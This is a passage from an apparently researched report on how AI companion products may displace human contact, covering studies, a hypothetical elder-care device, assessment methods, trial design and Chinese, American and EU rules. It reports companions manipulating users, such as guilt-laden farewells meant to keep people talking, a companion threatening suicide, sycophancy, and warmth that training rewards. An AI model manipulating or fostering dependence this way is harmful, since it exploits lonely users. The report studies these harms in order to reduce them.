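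The study can't show how common any of this is, because it had only sixteen volunteers, and the researchers approached some of them because they had posted about their relationships. The effect can also be the opposite. The woman whose companion threatened suicide is now afraid to try another AI relationship. It is also sometimes unclear who is responsible. A user had created that companion from a character in a book, but the company still decides what its characters may say.

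### Companion roles and signs of addiction

A companion's role might also affect how attached people become. *Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used software to extract 8,207 accounts of interactions with AI companions from 248,830 Reddit posts. The researchers grouped the companions into ten roles, such as soulmate, romantic partner, philosopher and coach, and looked for six signs of behavioural addiction in the accounts.

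Companions in the role of romantic partner stood out for changing users' moods (38 percent) and for strong attachment (15 percent), but signs of disruption to offline relationships and personal goals appeared more often with coaches (25 percent) and guardians (19 percent). If that reflects a real difference, a rule aimed only at romantic companions would miss some of the products that most affect human contact.

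The difference may not be real, though. People choose a companion's role, and someone whose life is already in disorder has more reason to want a coach. Disruption also includes missed goals, not just lost friends. The team took only popular posts from the largest forum, and dramatic stories tend to attract more votes than uneventful ones. Agarwal and colleagues present their findings as associations in what users report, and nobody has randomly assigned people to a coach or a soulmate.

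Another study of chatbot addiction, which PsyPost describes, suggests that loneliness was a major factor among people who depended on chatbots for company, but that giving the software human traits also contributed.

### Why companies might build these features anyway

Kirk and colleagues argue that training on brief exchanges can favour these features even if no developer intends it. Developers commonly show people alternative replies, ask which they prefer, and train the model to give more replies of the preferred kind. Judgements of a single conversation would favour warmer chatbots more than judgements made after longer use, because the warmer chatbots' advantage in the steering trial was greatest at the start.

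Judging chatbots after longer use would weaken the incentive to make them warmer but not remove it, since people still found the warmer ones more engaging after four weeks. Kirk and colleagues estimate that between 2023 and 2025, models became more relationship-seeking by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale. This trend fits their explanation, but it could have other causes, such as developers deliberately choosing friendlier personalities.

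Business measures can favour the same features. If a company tested the six farewells from the experiment and kept the one that made users stay longest, it would choose the hint of something more to say, which kept people six times as long as the polite farewell. Checking whether users intended to quit would not change that choice, because the hint did no worse on that measure, but it would count heavily against physical restraint and claims of need. Commercial pressure may therefore remove the crudest manipulation and leave the kind users barely notice.

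In a 2026 talk on the research, De Freitas called the moment when a user leaves "commercially exploitable". The wellness app Flourish shows that an app can do without manipulative farewells, but one example isn't enough to establish that its purpose or business model is the reason.

Companies can also profit from attachment after it has formed. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), which examines teenagers' overreliance on companions, describes how subscriptions, memory limits and a company's control of the service can turn emotional attachment into economic dependence. A teenager who might easily cancel a film service may keep paying for a companion if cancelling means losing two years of shared history. The proposed remedies include letting users control a companion's memory and take their data elsewhere, and supporting those who want to leave.

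### From attachment to loss of contact

Randomised evidence supports some of these features as causes of attachment or longer use, but none of them as a cause of lost contact.

| Feature | Effect on attachment or use in randomised trials | Effect on social life in randomised trials |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship-seeking manner | More attachment, with a peak at moderate strength | No discernible change in social health |
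| Emotional topics instead of politics | More reliance and self-disclosure | Time with people not measured |
| Memory of earlier conversations | Little or none | No discernible change in social health |
| Voice instead of text | No significant effect on emotional dependence | No significant effect on socialising |
| Manipulative farewells | Longer conversations on the day | Not measured |
| Companion's role | Not tested | Not tested |

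The evidence therefore supports Premise 4 well as a claim that designers make people attached to software, but it doesn't prove that a particular feature reduces the time they spend with other people. The trial in which people gave up AI assistants can't show the effect of a single feature, because it removed the whole product. The closest evidence is the finding that sycophantic chatbots made users less satisfied with their dealings with other people. The steering vector also increased sycophancy, so a warmer manner might reduce human contact over a longer period by making it seem less rewarding.

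A trial could test this by giving regular companion users either their usual companion or one that shows less relationship-seeking behaviour and doesn't pressure them to stay when they say goodbye. It would need to last several months and record how much time they spent with other people before and after the change. Including people who live alone would be especially useful, because they may benefit most from a warm companion but also be hurt most by losing contact with other people.

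## How to assess a product for this harm

A team can start assessing a product long before release. While the product is still a design, the team can list whose company it might replace and change the features most likely to cause that loss. Once there is a working version, testers can check how it replies to lonely or dependent users. No one can measure whether people see less of each other until after release, because a trial that follows users for months needs a finished product and many users. By then, people may already have less contact with others.

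To illustrate the steps, suppose a company is designing Perch, a voice companion for people over 65 who live alone. Perch chats with its owner in the evening, reminds her to take her tablets, orders her shopping and sends a short daily report to a relative.

### Listing the roles a product takes over

For each feature, the team should write down who would do the same thing if the product didn't exist, and who could lose human contact because the feature does it instead.

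| What Perch does | Who might do it otherwise | Who could lose contact | Design choice to question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chats in the evening | A friend or relative on the telephone, or nobody | The user and whoever she would have called | Whether Perch starts conversations or waits for her |
| Reminds her about tablets | A carer who visits | The user | Whether the company sells Perch as a replacement for visits |
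| Orders the shopping | Shop staff, and a neighbour who gives her a lift | The user and the neighbour | Whether Perch orders everything or leaves some errands |
| Sends a daily report | The user herself, when her daughter rings to ask | The user and her daughter | Whether the report replaces a call or prompts one |

The daily report is the feature least like a companion, but it could reduce the user's human contact the most. If her daughter used to call for 15 minutes every evening to check that she was all right, and now reads the report instead, the user loses an hour and three quarters of conversation a week, even if she never speaks to Perch. A team that considered only time spent with the device would miss this loss.

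The list has to include people who never use the product. Microsoft's *Foundations of assessing harm*, a guide for product teams, recommends asking what customers and other affected people value, how each group should benefit and how the technology could hurt them. For Perch, those other people include the daughter, the neighbour and the carers.

The team also needs to know how many likely users have few other social ties, because losing even brief exchanges matters more to these people. Recruiting interviewees through lunch clubs and day centres would miss people who don't attend.

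The team can then look for features that encourage people to treat the software as company. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* mentions humanlike language, personalisation, memory and phrases such as "I'm here for you". Given the trials that tested features one at a time, software that claims to have emotions or presses users to stay deserves more attention than software that remembers them. Small settings matter too, such as what Perch does if the telephone rings while it is talking.

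Some designs may protect human contact. *Robofriend* (2023), a technical report on a storytelling robot bear for nurseries, discusses the concern that the robot will replace contact with the teacher. The designers intend some of the children to listen to the bear while the teacher gives the others individual attention. This is a good answer if the teacher does spend the time that way. A nursery could check by measuring how much time she spends giving children individual attention during a week with the bear and a week without it.

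### What existing methods leave out

A team following the usual methods might never draw up such a list. *What 96 Designers Taught Us About Harm* (Namer and Joines, 2025) reports a 2023 survey that asked American designers of consumer products which type of harm was most important in their work. The options were physical, emotional, financial, privacy and societal harm, plus "other", and none of the examples given with them involved losing human company. The paper also notes that, of six quick tools for anticipating harm, only Spotify's helps designers rank the harms they find, so a team that did think of isolation would get little help in deciding how much it mattered.

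*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2023) reviews 172 articles and frameworks and sorts the harms into five types: demeaning or inaccurate representation of social groups, unfair distribution of resources, poorer performance for some groups, interpersonal harms and societal harms. Isolation is not among the four kinds of interpersonal harm it lists, which are loss of agency, technology-facilitated violence, diminished health and well-being, and privacy violations. A team could file loneliness under well-being, but none of the taxonomy's 20 sub-types would prompt the team to ask whether people will see less of each other. The researchers finished coding their sources in July 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and they warn that any taxonomy can divert attention from harms it omits.

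*A broad taxonomy of AI chatbot harms caused to individual users* is more specialised and does include "impact on real relationships" and overdependency among its 11 groups. But it concentrates on chatbot users, so it would be less useful for identifying what the neighbour loses.

Microsoft also has a method called harms modelling, which covers injuries, denial of important services, infringement of human rights and erosion of democratic and societal structures. None of these categories names isolation, though a team could count it as a psychological injury. The most useful part is a set of sentences for teams to complete, with separate versions for intended use, unintended use, system errors and deliberate misuse. The intended-use version suits Perch well: "If a daughter used the daily report to check on her mother, then her mother could experience fewer telephone calls."

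That sentence matters because many assessments look for faults. For example, Microsoft's *Types of AI harm*, a guide for product designers, discusses biased and unsafe output. Perch could be free of both and still reduce contact by working as its designers intended. Harms modelling is qualitative, so it can help a team notice the lost calls but can't estimate how many there will be.

The British standard BS 8611 gives guidance on the ethical design of robots. According to *RoboTed* (Winfield and Winkle, 2020), the 2016 edition lists 20 ethical hazards, including deception, addiction and anthropomorphisation (treating a robot as if it were human). Winfield and Winkle apply the standard to an imaginary robot teddy bear. They see a medium risk that a child will play with it obsessively and neglect her family, and suggest that the bear could announce that it needs to sleep. They see a high risk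 that parents will come to rely on its child-minding function, which lets them watch and speak to the child remotely, and recommend removing that function.

In this example, isolation results from addiction and overtrust. A team that looked only for those hazards would miss a care robot that lets a council cancel visits, even though nobody is addicted to it. The sleeping bear limits only the time spent playing, and the child might then go to the television instead of her parents. BSI (2023), the standards body, says that the current edition covers psychological and social hazards, but cautions that the suggested remedies may not be sufficient in every situation. Winfield and Winkle note that psychological risks are hard to quantify because some hazards, such as overtrust, have no agreed measure. Contact is easier to measure because a team can count conversations.

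Social Impact Effects Analysis comes closest to what Perch's team needs. In *FMEA-Inspired Analysis for Social Impact of Engineered Products*, Armstrong, Mattson and colleagues adapted it from a method in which engineers list the ways each part of a machine could fail and rate how serious each failure would be. The adapted version covers benefits as well as harms, and includes effects that continue over time. According to Brigham Young University's summary, *Social impact evaluation analysis*, it also considers different groups of people and rates uncertainty instead of how easily engineers could detect a failure. The method's categories of impact include family and social networks.

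Designers rate each effect from 1 to 10 for magnitude, likelihood and uncertainty. For a harm, they then calculate:

**Priority = −(11 − uncertainty) × magnitude × likelihood**

The worst possible score is −1,000, and the method generally recommends design work on anything below −343. Suppose Perch's team gives the lost telephone calls a magnitude of 8 and a likelihood of 6. With an uncertainty of 2, the score is −432 and the team should change the design. With an uncertainty of 8, it is only −144. The calls matter just as much in both cases, so the method gives worse scores to harms that researchers already understand, and nobody yet understands what Perch does over a year. The method partly makes up for this by recommending research on any effect with an uncertainty of 7 or more. The team should therefore run a trial rather than be reassured by the −144. All three ratings are the team's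 own judgements, so the method does not measure contact itself.

### Testing how a model replies

Once Perch has a working language model, testers can find out what it would say to lonely people. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) uses 368 test messages based on Reddit posts about AI companionship. In one, a user tells the chatbot that only it truly understands them. A reply that presents the AI as better than people counts as reinforcing isolation, while one that suggests talking to friends or family counts as redirecting the user to humans. All four models in the study encouraged companionship much more often than they set boundaries, though newer models have since overtaken them.

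Assessing how a chatbot treats someone who grows more attached during a conversation requires testing it over more than one message. In *CoMPASS*, Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026) had a language model play four users, including a recently widowed retiree who begins with small talk. They ran 800 conversations of up to 12 turns with eight models from four companies. Two other models scored every reply from 0 to 3 on seven signals, including whether it endorsed the AI as a substitute for human relationships.

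According to the main judge, six of the eight models reinforced attachment significantly more when the user treated the chatbot as human, expressed affection and depended on it than when the user did none of these. Models from the same company behaved fairly alike, while models from different companies differed more. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign that training choices matter, which would mean companies can change the behaviour.

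The judges are a weak point, because a company could pass or fail depending on which one it used. Their overall scores had a correlation of 0.80 across all the conversations, but they reached opposite conclusions on 10 of 24 planned comparisons. For the signal about substituting for people, the correlation was only 0.49. Using human experts would not remove the problem. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies agreed with each other only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

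Tests also differ in their exceptions. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) uses an AI grader to check whether an assistant fails to encourage human connection, for instance by approving of a lonely user's withdrawal from friends. The grader doesn't count this behaviour if the user asked for an AI companion, best friend or confidant. This exception is reasonable for a general assistant, but it would exempt almost everything Perch says.

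Real support is also hard to tell from pleasant talk. *CompanionBench* (2026) tries to score them separately, and models built for role-play ranked near the bottom despite being the most immersive. In *CompanionSim* (Anthis, Díaz and Shelby, 2026), people who read and rated conversations, many of them simulated, found chatbots less likable and trustworthy when they behaved like companions. By contrast, participants in the steering trial by Kirk and colleagues talked to the chatbot themselves and liked a warmer one more. Testers who only read transcripts may therefore underestimate how appealing a companion is to the person talking to it.

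OpenAI has included emotional reliance in its standard tests for new models since October 2025. The test looks for signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes how AI graders check replies against company policy. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 passed 50.7 percent of the time and the October version 97.6 percent. OpenAI built the test around cases its models were getting wrong, so neither figure is a pass rate for ordinary conversations.

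OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports further tests for users under 18, with whom the model should not present itself as a substitute for real relationships. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, reports that Common Sense Media tested the finished product and found that the promised protections did not work as OpenAI had said. Testers therefore need to try the finished product as well as the underlying model. Outsiders can also use open tests, such as the one in OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), which more than 80 mental health experts helped to develop.

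### Why good replies are not enough

These tests assess what a model writes, and OpenAI describes its own emotional-reliance test as covering "output". Perch would score well if it told a woman every night that she deserves human friends too, even if she agreed and then talked to it for another hour without gaining any human company. A supermarket self-checkout would also score perfectly because it never claims to understand anyone, though it can replace contact with a cashier. Testing replies would not detect the cancelled visits or the daughter's missing calls.

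A poor score can also mislead, since a chatbot that accepts a shy man's affection might give him the confidence to go out. *CoMPASS* can't show whether this happens, because the researchers told its simulated users to keep escalating even when the chatbot pushed back. The benchmark can show that a model encouraged a simulated user to see people, but not whether a real person would then do so.

Testers can learn a little more about users' lives from real conversations. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment. ChatGPT now has more than a billion weekly users, so the same share would be over 1.5 million people. But software that looks for such signs can miss many cases. In one test in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), three models combined found only 44 percent of the cases of distress after a conflict,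 although they raised no false alarms. Testers also see only what users chose to tell the chatbot, however well the software works.

### Choosing a study after release

To find out whether people lose contact, researchers have to study the people. The main designs answer different questions.

| Design | What it can identify | What it can't identify |
|---|---|---|
| Survey at one time | Which users have little company, and how many | Whether the product caused it |
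| Panel that follows the same people | Whether contact changes after people start using the product or use it more | Whether something else, such as a bereavement, caused both changes |
| Trial that introduces the product | The effect of getting it | The effect on people who would not take part, or after years of use |
| Deactivation experiment | The effect of stopping on existing users | What they gave up when they started |
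| Trial of a single feature | Whether that feature changes contact | Whether the whole product does |

A survey is a cheap way for Perch's makers to learn who their users are, provided it includes people who have stopped using the device. A panel study is more informative if it begins before people buy the device and also follows similar people who don't buy it. Neither method can completely rule out selection effects.

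A waiting list would make a better trial. The company could give Perch to a random half of the people who apply and make the rest wait six months. Everyone in the trial would want the device, so the results would apply to likely buyers better than results from trials that pay people to try a chatbot. Nobody would have to give up a companion they already depend on.

That last problem makes deactivation harder to justify for very isolated users. Deactivation could also miss the loss of contact caused by the daily report, because the daughter may have filled her evenings with something else and may not start calling again. To test the report, the company could switch it off for a random half of users, or replace it with a message suggesting a call. This would be direct evidence on premise 4, that a feature of the design caused the loss of contact.

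Randomising individuals can also underestimate the harm. If half the residents of a housing scheme get Perch and stop coming to the common room, the other half lose company too, so the two groups would look similar. Researchers could avoid this by randomising whole buildings instead, though they would need more people, because neighbours' social lives tend to change together.

Whatever its design, the study should measure contact directly. It should ask people whom they spoke to yesterday, for how long, and whether in person or by telephone, rather than asking about a typical week. The questions should cover shop staff and neighbours, whom the Lubben scale can leave out. The study should also measure loneliness, but a better score on the UCLA scale might mean only that people count Perch as company. It should survey relatives as well, because a daughter may miss phone calls with her mother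 more than her mother does.

Researchers should report results separately for people who had few social ties at the start, and decide who belongs in that group before seeing the data. They should also follow everyone for at least six months, and preferably a year, including people who stop using Perch after a week. Effects on contact can take time to appear, as they did in the trial where people gave up AI assistants.

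### Perch in numbers

Suppose the waiting-list trial produces these results after six months:

| | With Perch | On the waiting list |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent with Perch | 40 minutes a day | None |
| Contact with other people | 83 minutes a day | 95 minutes a day |
| Speak to nobody on most days | 13% | 10% |
| Often lonely | 26% | 30% |

Perch's users spend 40 minutes a day on it and have 12 minutes less human contact, so the displacement rate is 0.3 (12 ÷ 40). Over a week, they lose 84 minutes of contact.

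The number needed to harm is the number of people who have to receive a product for one more of them to have a bad outcome:

**Number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (risk with the product − risk without it)**

Here it is 1 ÷ (0.13 − 0.10), or about 33. For every 33 people who get Perch, one more speaks to nobody on most days. For every 25 who get it, one fewer is often lonely (1 ÷ 0.04). An assessor would recommend Perch after measuring only loneliness but might want to ban it after measuring only contact.

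The average also hides who bears the harm. Suppose a third of the participants had few ties at the start:

| Ties at the start | Speak to nobody on most days, with Perch | The same, on the waiting list | Number needed to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 28% | 20% | About 13 |
| More | 5.5% | 5% | 200 |

If 60,000 people like these owned Perch, about 1,800 more of them would speak to nobody on most days, including 1,600 who had few ties to begin with.

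A number needed to harm depends heavily on what counts as harm. Someone who drops from ten hours of company a week to five might not count as harmed, while someone who loses a single weekly conversation might. It is also a net figure, so readers can't tell from it whether Perch helped some people to meet others while cutting off a larger number. The study should therefore report the minutes as well.

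To see whether a trial could detect the loss, we need to know how much contact varies between people. If the standard deviation is 120 minutes a day, a loss of 12 minutes is 0.1 standard deviations. The usual formula for comparing two equal groups is:

**People per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (effect in standard deviations)²**

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance. The 0.84 gives the trial 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect if it exists. An effect of 0.1 requires about 1,570 people per group, while Guingrich and Graziano's trial of Replika had fewer than 80.

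Measuring contact before the trial reduces the number of people needed, because researchers can then allow for how sociable people already were. They multiply the sample size by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between people's scores at the start and at the end. With a correlation of 0.8, they need only 36 percent as many people, or about 565 per group. But contact varies a lot from day to day, so a one-day diary may give a much lower correlation. At 0.5, the trial would need about 1,180 per group. Recording several days each time would raise the correlation.

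These are the numbers of people who must finish the study, so if a fifth drop out, the company should recruit about 710 per group to end up with 565. Detecting a loss of 0.1 standard deviations among isolated people alone would take the same number of isolated people, so the company would have to recruit more of them. Detecting the rise from 10 to 13 percent would take about 1,770 people per group if the analysis doesn't adjust for their lives before the study.

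A trial just large enough to detect a loss still leaves the size of the loss uncertain. With 1,570 people per group, or 565 with a correlation of 0.8, the 95 percent confidence interval around the 12-minute loss would run from about 4 to 20 minutes. The displacement rate could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.5.

### Deciding when to redesign

Minutes and people are better units than standard deviations for deciding whether an effect is large enough to act on. For Perch's users, a small-sounding effect of 0.1 standard deviations means 84 minutes a week, which could be a friend's regular visit.

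The right threshold also depends on what users would lose from the remedy. Suppose a trial finds that replacing the daily report with a suggestion to ring restores 8 of the 12 minutes and makes nobody lonelier. The company should make that change even though the effect is small, because users lose almost nothing. Removing the evening conversations might restore the other 4 minutes but would also take away the relief from loneliness they provide, so it would need a much stronger justification.

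One reasonable approach is to adopt any change that restores contact and keeps the benefits, and to set a separate limit for isolated users. The limit might be one additional person left with almost no company for every 50 who get the product. Perch's rate of one in 13 would be well over that limit, so the company would have to redesign the device before selling more to isolated people. A product should not pass on the basis of an inconclusive trial, where the confidence interval still includes losses above the limit.

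The company shouldn't set the limit alone, because it earns more if the limit is generous. Isolated people know best how they would weigh an easier evening against a lost visit, but their relatives and neighbours are affected too. A panel of all these people could choose the limit, perhaps through the deliberative polling that the Sparrows propose for aged care, and a regulator could enforce it. The panel should choose the limit before anyone sees the results, because a company that has already invested in production can find almost any result acceptable.

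The company knows how long each person uses Perch and which version she has, but not whether her daughter visits. Outside researchers can ask about the visits, but they have to rely on users' memories for usage time and version, and they can't switch features on and off. Outsiders face similar limits with larger products. Only OpenAI can fully check its estimate of how many ChatGPT users show signs of attachment, whereas anyone can examine the code and transcripts that Singh and colleagues published.

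Assessors could learn a lot without reading anyone's private conversations. For users who consent, they need the dates and minutes of use and a record of which features were on. They also need the company to assign features at random when asked, and the right to publish without its approval. The academics who studied Facebook and Instagram had a similar right to publish, but Meta had to agree to take part. China already requires assessments of some companion services. Such a requirement could stop companies from refusing to take part in outside studies if it included access for outsiders.

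Companies already test features on random groups of users to see what keeps people using a product. At little extra cost, they could also ask some of those users which people they spoke to the previous day.

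## Requirements on software that acts as a companion

Since 15 July 2026, companies that offer AI companions to the public in China may not make replacing social contact a goal of the service. The ban is part of the Interim Measures for the Administration of AI Anthropomorphic Interaction Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China issued with four other agencies. American states have passed narrower laws, mostly to prevent suicide and protect children, and some AI developers have written rules for how their models should treat users' relationships. No study described here has tested whether any of these requirements leads people to spend more time together, so the evidence for them is indirect.

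### Bans on an aim

Article 10 of the Measures bans the goals of replacing social interaction, controlling users' psychology, and inducing addiction or dependence. シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a law firm's translation, provides the full text in Japanese. The reasoning behind such a ban is that individually harmless messages can be harmful together. 法治日报's *从拟人化互动服务管理看人工智能治理中的规范延展* (2026), a commentary in China's *Legal Daily*, argues that when every message complies but the whole amounts to emotional manipulation, regulators have to examine the product's design and goals.

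The article restricts only what a company aims to do, so a company that wanted only to entertain people could comply even if thousands of its users stopped seeing their friends. Aims are also hard to prove, since a company is unlikely to write in a planning document that it wants to replace friends. Inspectors could instead look at what the company rewards. If it tests several goodbye messages and keeps the one that holds users in conversation longest, it will struggle to show that it isn't trying to make them dependent.

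Advertisements are easier to check because they are public. In 法治日报's *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法》施行 “机械陪伴者”如何通过伦理安全关* (2026), the law professor Zhang Li proposes that makers of companion robots should not promise to "replace family affection" or "cure loneliness", because they can't prove such claims and buyers may believe them. In the trials of companion chatbots, relief from loneliness soon wore off, which supports Zhang's objection to the second promise. A similar rule could stop the makers of Perch from selling it to councils as a replacement for carers' visits.

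Article 8 comes closer to banning the harm itself. It covers excessive catering to users, inducing emotional dependence or addiction, and damaging users' real relationships, but English versions connect these differently. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) joins them with "and", while Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) uses "or". The Chinese has only a comma before the words about relationships. Damaging relationships is enough to break the rule if "or" is right, but if "and" is right, a regulator would also have to show that the company catered excessively to users or made them dependent. Either way, the regulator would need evidence about users' lives as well as their chats.

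### What the Chinese rules leave out

The Measures apply to services that simulate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating, and that offer continuing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research, unless these involve continuing emotional interaction. Carnegie Endowment (2026) pointed out that the impact of the earlier draft would depend heavily on whether it covered only companions or nearly all chatbots. The final version is narrower because it adds the word "continuing" to the draft's reference to emotional interaction.

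Because of their exclusions, the Measures don't address much of the human contact that software may displace. The best experimental evidence of displacement by AI comes from people who gave up assistants they used mainly for work, a use the Measures don't cover. They also don't cover self-checkouts, or a device that provides no companionship but lets a council cancel a carer's visit.

Products also change their role as people use them. 张 (2026), in *从“功能漂移”到“成本倒逼”*, an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, calls this "functional drift" and doubts that regulators can draw the line by type of service when general chatbots can also cause emotional dependence. The student who told ChatGPT he was tired of studying, and ended up asking it what was wrong, is a small example. In principle, the Measures apply according to how a service interacts with people, whatever its label, so an assistant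 that becomes a regular confidant could be covered. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* notes that the Measures leave much of that judgement to the companies.

The Measures give special protection only to minors and older people, so isolated younger adults get none. 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the Measures for classifying vulnerable users by a single standard and propose also considering a person's mental state. Having few social ties would be another reasonable criterion, though a company would have to ask intrusive questions to apply it.

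### Reminders

Reminders are the most common requirement, but the details differ:

| | China | California (SB 243) | New York (S3008C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling users they are talking to AI | Everyone | When a reasonable person might think otherwise | Everyone |
| Repeated reminders | Time spent, after every two hours of continuous use | To take a break, every three hours, for known minors | That the companion is not human, every three hours |
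| Users at risk of suicide | Intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact | Have a protocol against producing content on suicide or self-harm | Detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services |
| Inducing dependence in adults | Banned | No equivalent rule | No equivalent rule |

If Chinese companies notice that a user is becoming too dependent, they must also show a pop-up saying that the replies come from AI. An inspector can check the timed reminder by using the app for two hours, but can't easily tell whether the company noticed every dependent user.

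The timed reminders would miss many of the people this report is concerned with. The widower who left his bridge club talks to his companion for an hour each evening, so he would never see one. If a break resets the clock, neither would someone who talks for five hours a day in three 100-minute sessions. A limit based on daily or weekly use would catch both more reliably, although it would not distinguish a man who has cancelled his plans to talk for five hours from a woman who talks for as long but cannot leave her bed.

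Reminders that a companion is not human probably repeat what most users already know. In the chatbot trials, people who knew they were talking to AI still felt less lonely afterwards, and some became attached to it. Reminders do address part of the Sparrows' complaint about deception, and they matter for young children and people with dementia. But there is little reason to expect them to lead an adult to spend more time with other people.

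The reminders might even harm users. The Chinese pop-up targets the most attached users, and it could appear just after one of them has confided something painful. That person might feel foolish and then either call a friend or tell nobody. No trial described here compared users who got such reminders with users who didn't. A company could run one cheaply, with a third group whose message suggested calling someone they had mentioned, and ask all three groups whom they had spoken to that week.

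In *给“AI陪伴”划定安全边界* (钟, 2026), Yao Rong, an education scholar at East China Normal University, says that pop-ups and a children's mode don't prove that a company has done its duty. Yao thinks regulators should also ask whether the design encourages endless interaction and whether the company acts effectively on the risks it finds.

### Letting users leave

Article 19 requires companion software to give users an easy way to leave. When a user asks to leave, whether by closing a window, speaking or typing a keyword, the service must stop promptly and may not delay them by continuing the conversation.

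This requirement has better experimental support than the reminders, because manipulative farewells keep people talking longer. It is also easy to test. Inspectors could repeat the audit of farewells by De Freitas and colleagues, but they would need to decide what counts as asking to leave. A rule that required companies to respond only to an exact phrase would miss most real goodbyes, such as "I should probably get some sleep."

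The rule would probably increase human contact only slightly, at least at first, because even the most effective farewell delayed people only briefly. The best argument for the rule is that users would lose almost nothing, since they would still have the companion, just without its pleas to stay.

Just Security describes similar but narrower laws in Oregon and Washington that take effect on 1 January 2027. Both ban certain manipulative tactics, including messages that simulate abandonment, but only when the user is a minor.

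### Children and people in crisis

China bans virtual partners and virtual relatives for everyone under 18. Other companion services must get a parent's consent for children under 14 and provide all minors with a special mode that has time limits and reminders of real life. Parents must be able to receive safety alerts, see a summary of use, block particular characters and limit spending.

Part of the worry behind these rules is that companion software will replace human contact. 钟's article describes a boy who began talking to AI before he started school. His mother says that he lost interest in playing outside, became irritable and talked less to his family. A 2025 survey of more than 8,500 Chinese schoolchildren, which Just Security cites, found that about a fifth preferred chatting only with AI to chatting with real people. Neither the mother's account nor the survey shows that AI caused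 children to withdraw from people.

Enforcement depends on knowing users' ages. 钟 found that apps including EVE and MoMood now ask anyone who claims to be an adult for their name, identity number and an emergency contact, and that some apps lock minors out from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. Children can still register with an adult's details. On Maoxiang, a companion app owned by ByteDance, the children's mode offers only four characters: a physics teacher, a homework helper, an English teacher and a tutor in classical Chinese. This excludes the virtual girlfriend, along with any character with whom a shy 15-year-old might practise asking someone to the cinema.

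The crisis rules are the only part of the Chinese system that requires a companion service to involve another person. If a user shows signs of a threat to their life or faces a serious financial loss, the company must intervene and contact their guardian or emergency contact. This could save lives, since some users tell their companions about suicidal thoughts. But the most isolated people may have nobody to name when they register, and others may stop confiding in the app if they think the company will contact a relative. Referral to a crisis service, as in New York, doesn't depend on having a friend or relative, but it puts the user in touch with a stranger.

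### Assessments and penalties

A Chinese provider has to assess its service and report to the provincial authorities before launch, when it adds relevant features, after a major technical change, and when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The authorities review the reports every year. App stores must check that a companion app has completed its assessment and can refuse to list one that hasn't.

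The assessment covers safety measures, training data, emergencies, complaints, protection for minors and older people, and how many people use the service and for how long. Just Security notes that it has no separate category for emotional dependence. It has none for human contact either, so a company could file a complete report on Perch without finding out that its owners' daughters had stopped calling. The assessment would be much more relevant to Article 10 if it also required companies to survey users and similar non-users about their contact with people.

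The fines are small. For a serious violation, or a refusal to correct one, they range from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000) where no other law sets a penalty. They can reach 200,000 yuan only if the violation endangers life or health and causes actual harm, and a loss of social contact alone is unlikely to qualify. The authorities' power to suspend new registrations or close a service is a much stronger threat. Latham & Watkins thinks the rules probably don't apply to providers based outside China.

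American law mostly takes effect after harm has occurred. Just Security contrasts China's checks before launch with the lawsuits and penalties that companies in California and New York may face later. The US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to answer questions about their companion chatbots in September 2025, but almost a year later it had not produced a rule, a settlement or an enforcement action.

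The European Union's AI Act classifies systems by risk and has no separate category for companions. It requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. It also bans using manipulative techniques, or exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation, in ways that distort their behaviour and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A companion that pressed a lonely pensioner to stay at home might break that rule. But delaying him by a minute would not be significant harm, and it would be difficult to show that hundreds of such delays had ended his friendships.

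### Rules developers set for themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic have each written a document that sets out how their models should behave, including when users turn to them for company. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section to its Model Spec on supporting users' connections to the wider world, even if they see the assistant as a companion. Anthropic's constitution for Claude allows the model to give emotional support while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support.

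These rules cover ordinary assistants as well as companions, so they can address some of the drift that the Chinese exclusions may miss. Outsiders can also partly check them with tests such as *INTIMA* and *CoMPASS*. But a developer can rewrite its own rules at any time, and a good reply does not replace a visit from a friend. A housebound woman who has already said she has nobody might be hurt by hearing every evening about the value of other people.

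### Limiting warmth and the reward for time spent

Critics of companion software also want companies to stop treating long conversations as a sign of success. A regulator could require companies to disclose which measures they use to train models and choose between designs, and forbid them from using time spent as a target. Auditors with access to internal records could check compliance fairly directly. But companies could switch to a measure that closely follows time spent, such as how many days a week users return. Judging a companion by whether users are still glad they use it after six months would be harder to manipulate, but a contented user may still have lost contact with other people.

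A second approach would limit relationship-seeking behaviour. Kirk and colleagues showed that researchers can score models on this behaviour, so a regulator could set a maximum score, or require a less personal manner unless the user asks for more. Their trial provides evidence that this would reduce attachment, but none that it would protect users' social lives. Zhang Li makes a more modest proposal, that makers of companion robots assess and limit interactive features that might induce dependence or heavy spending. This would still allow warmth that does neither.

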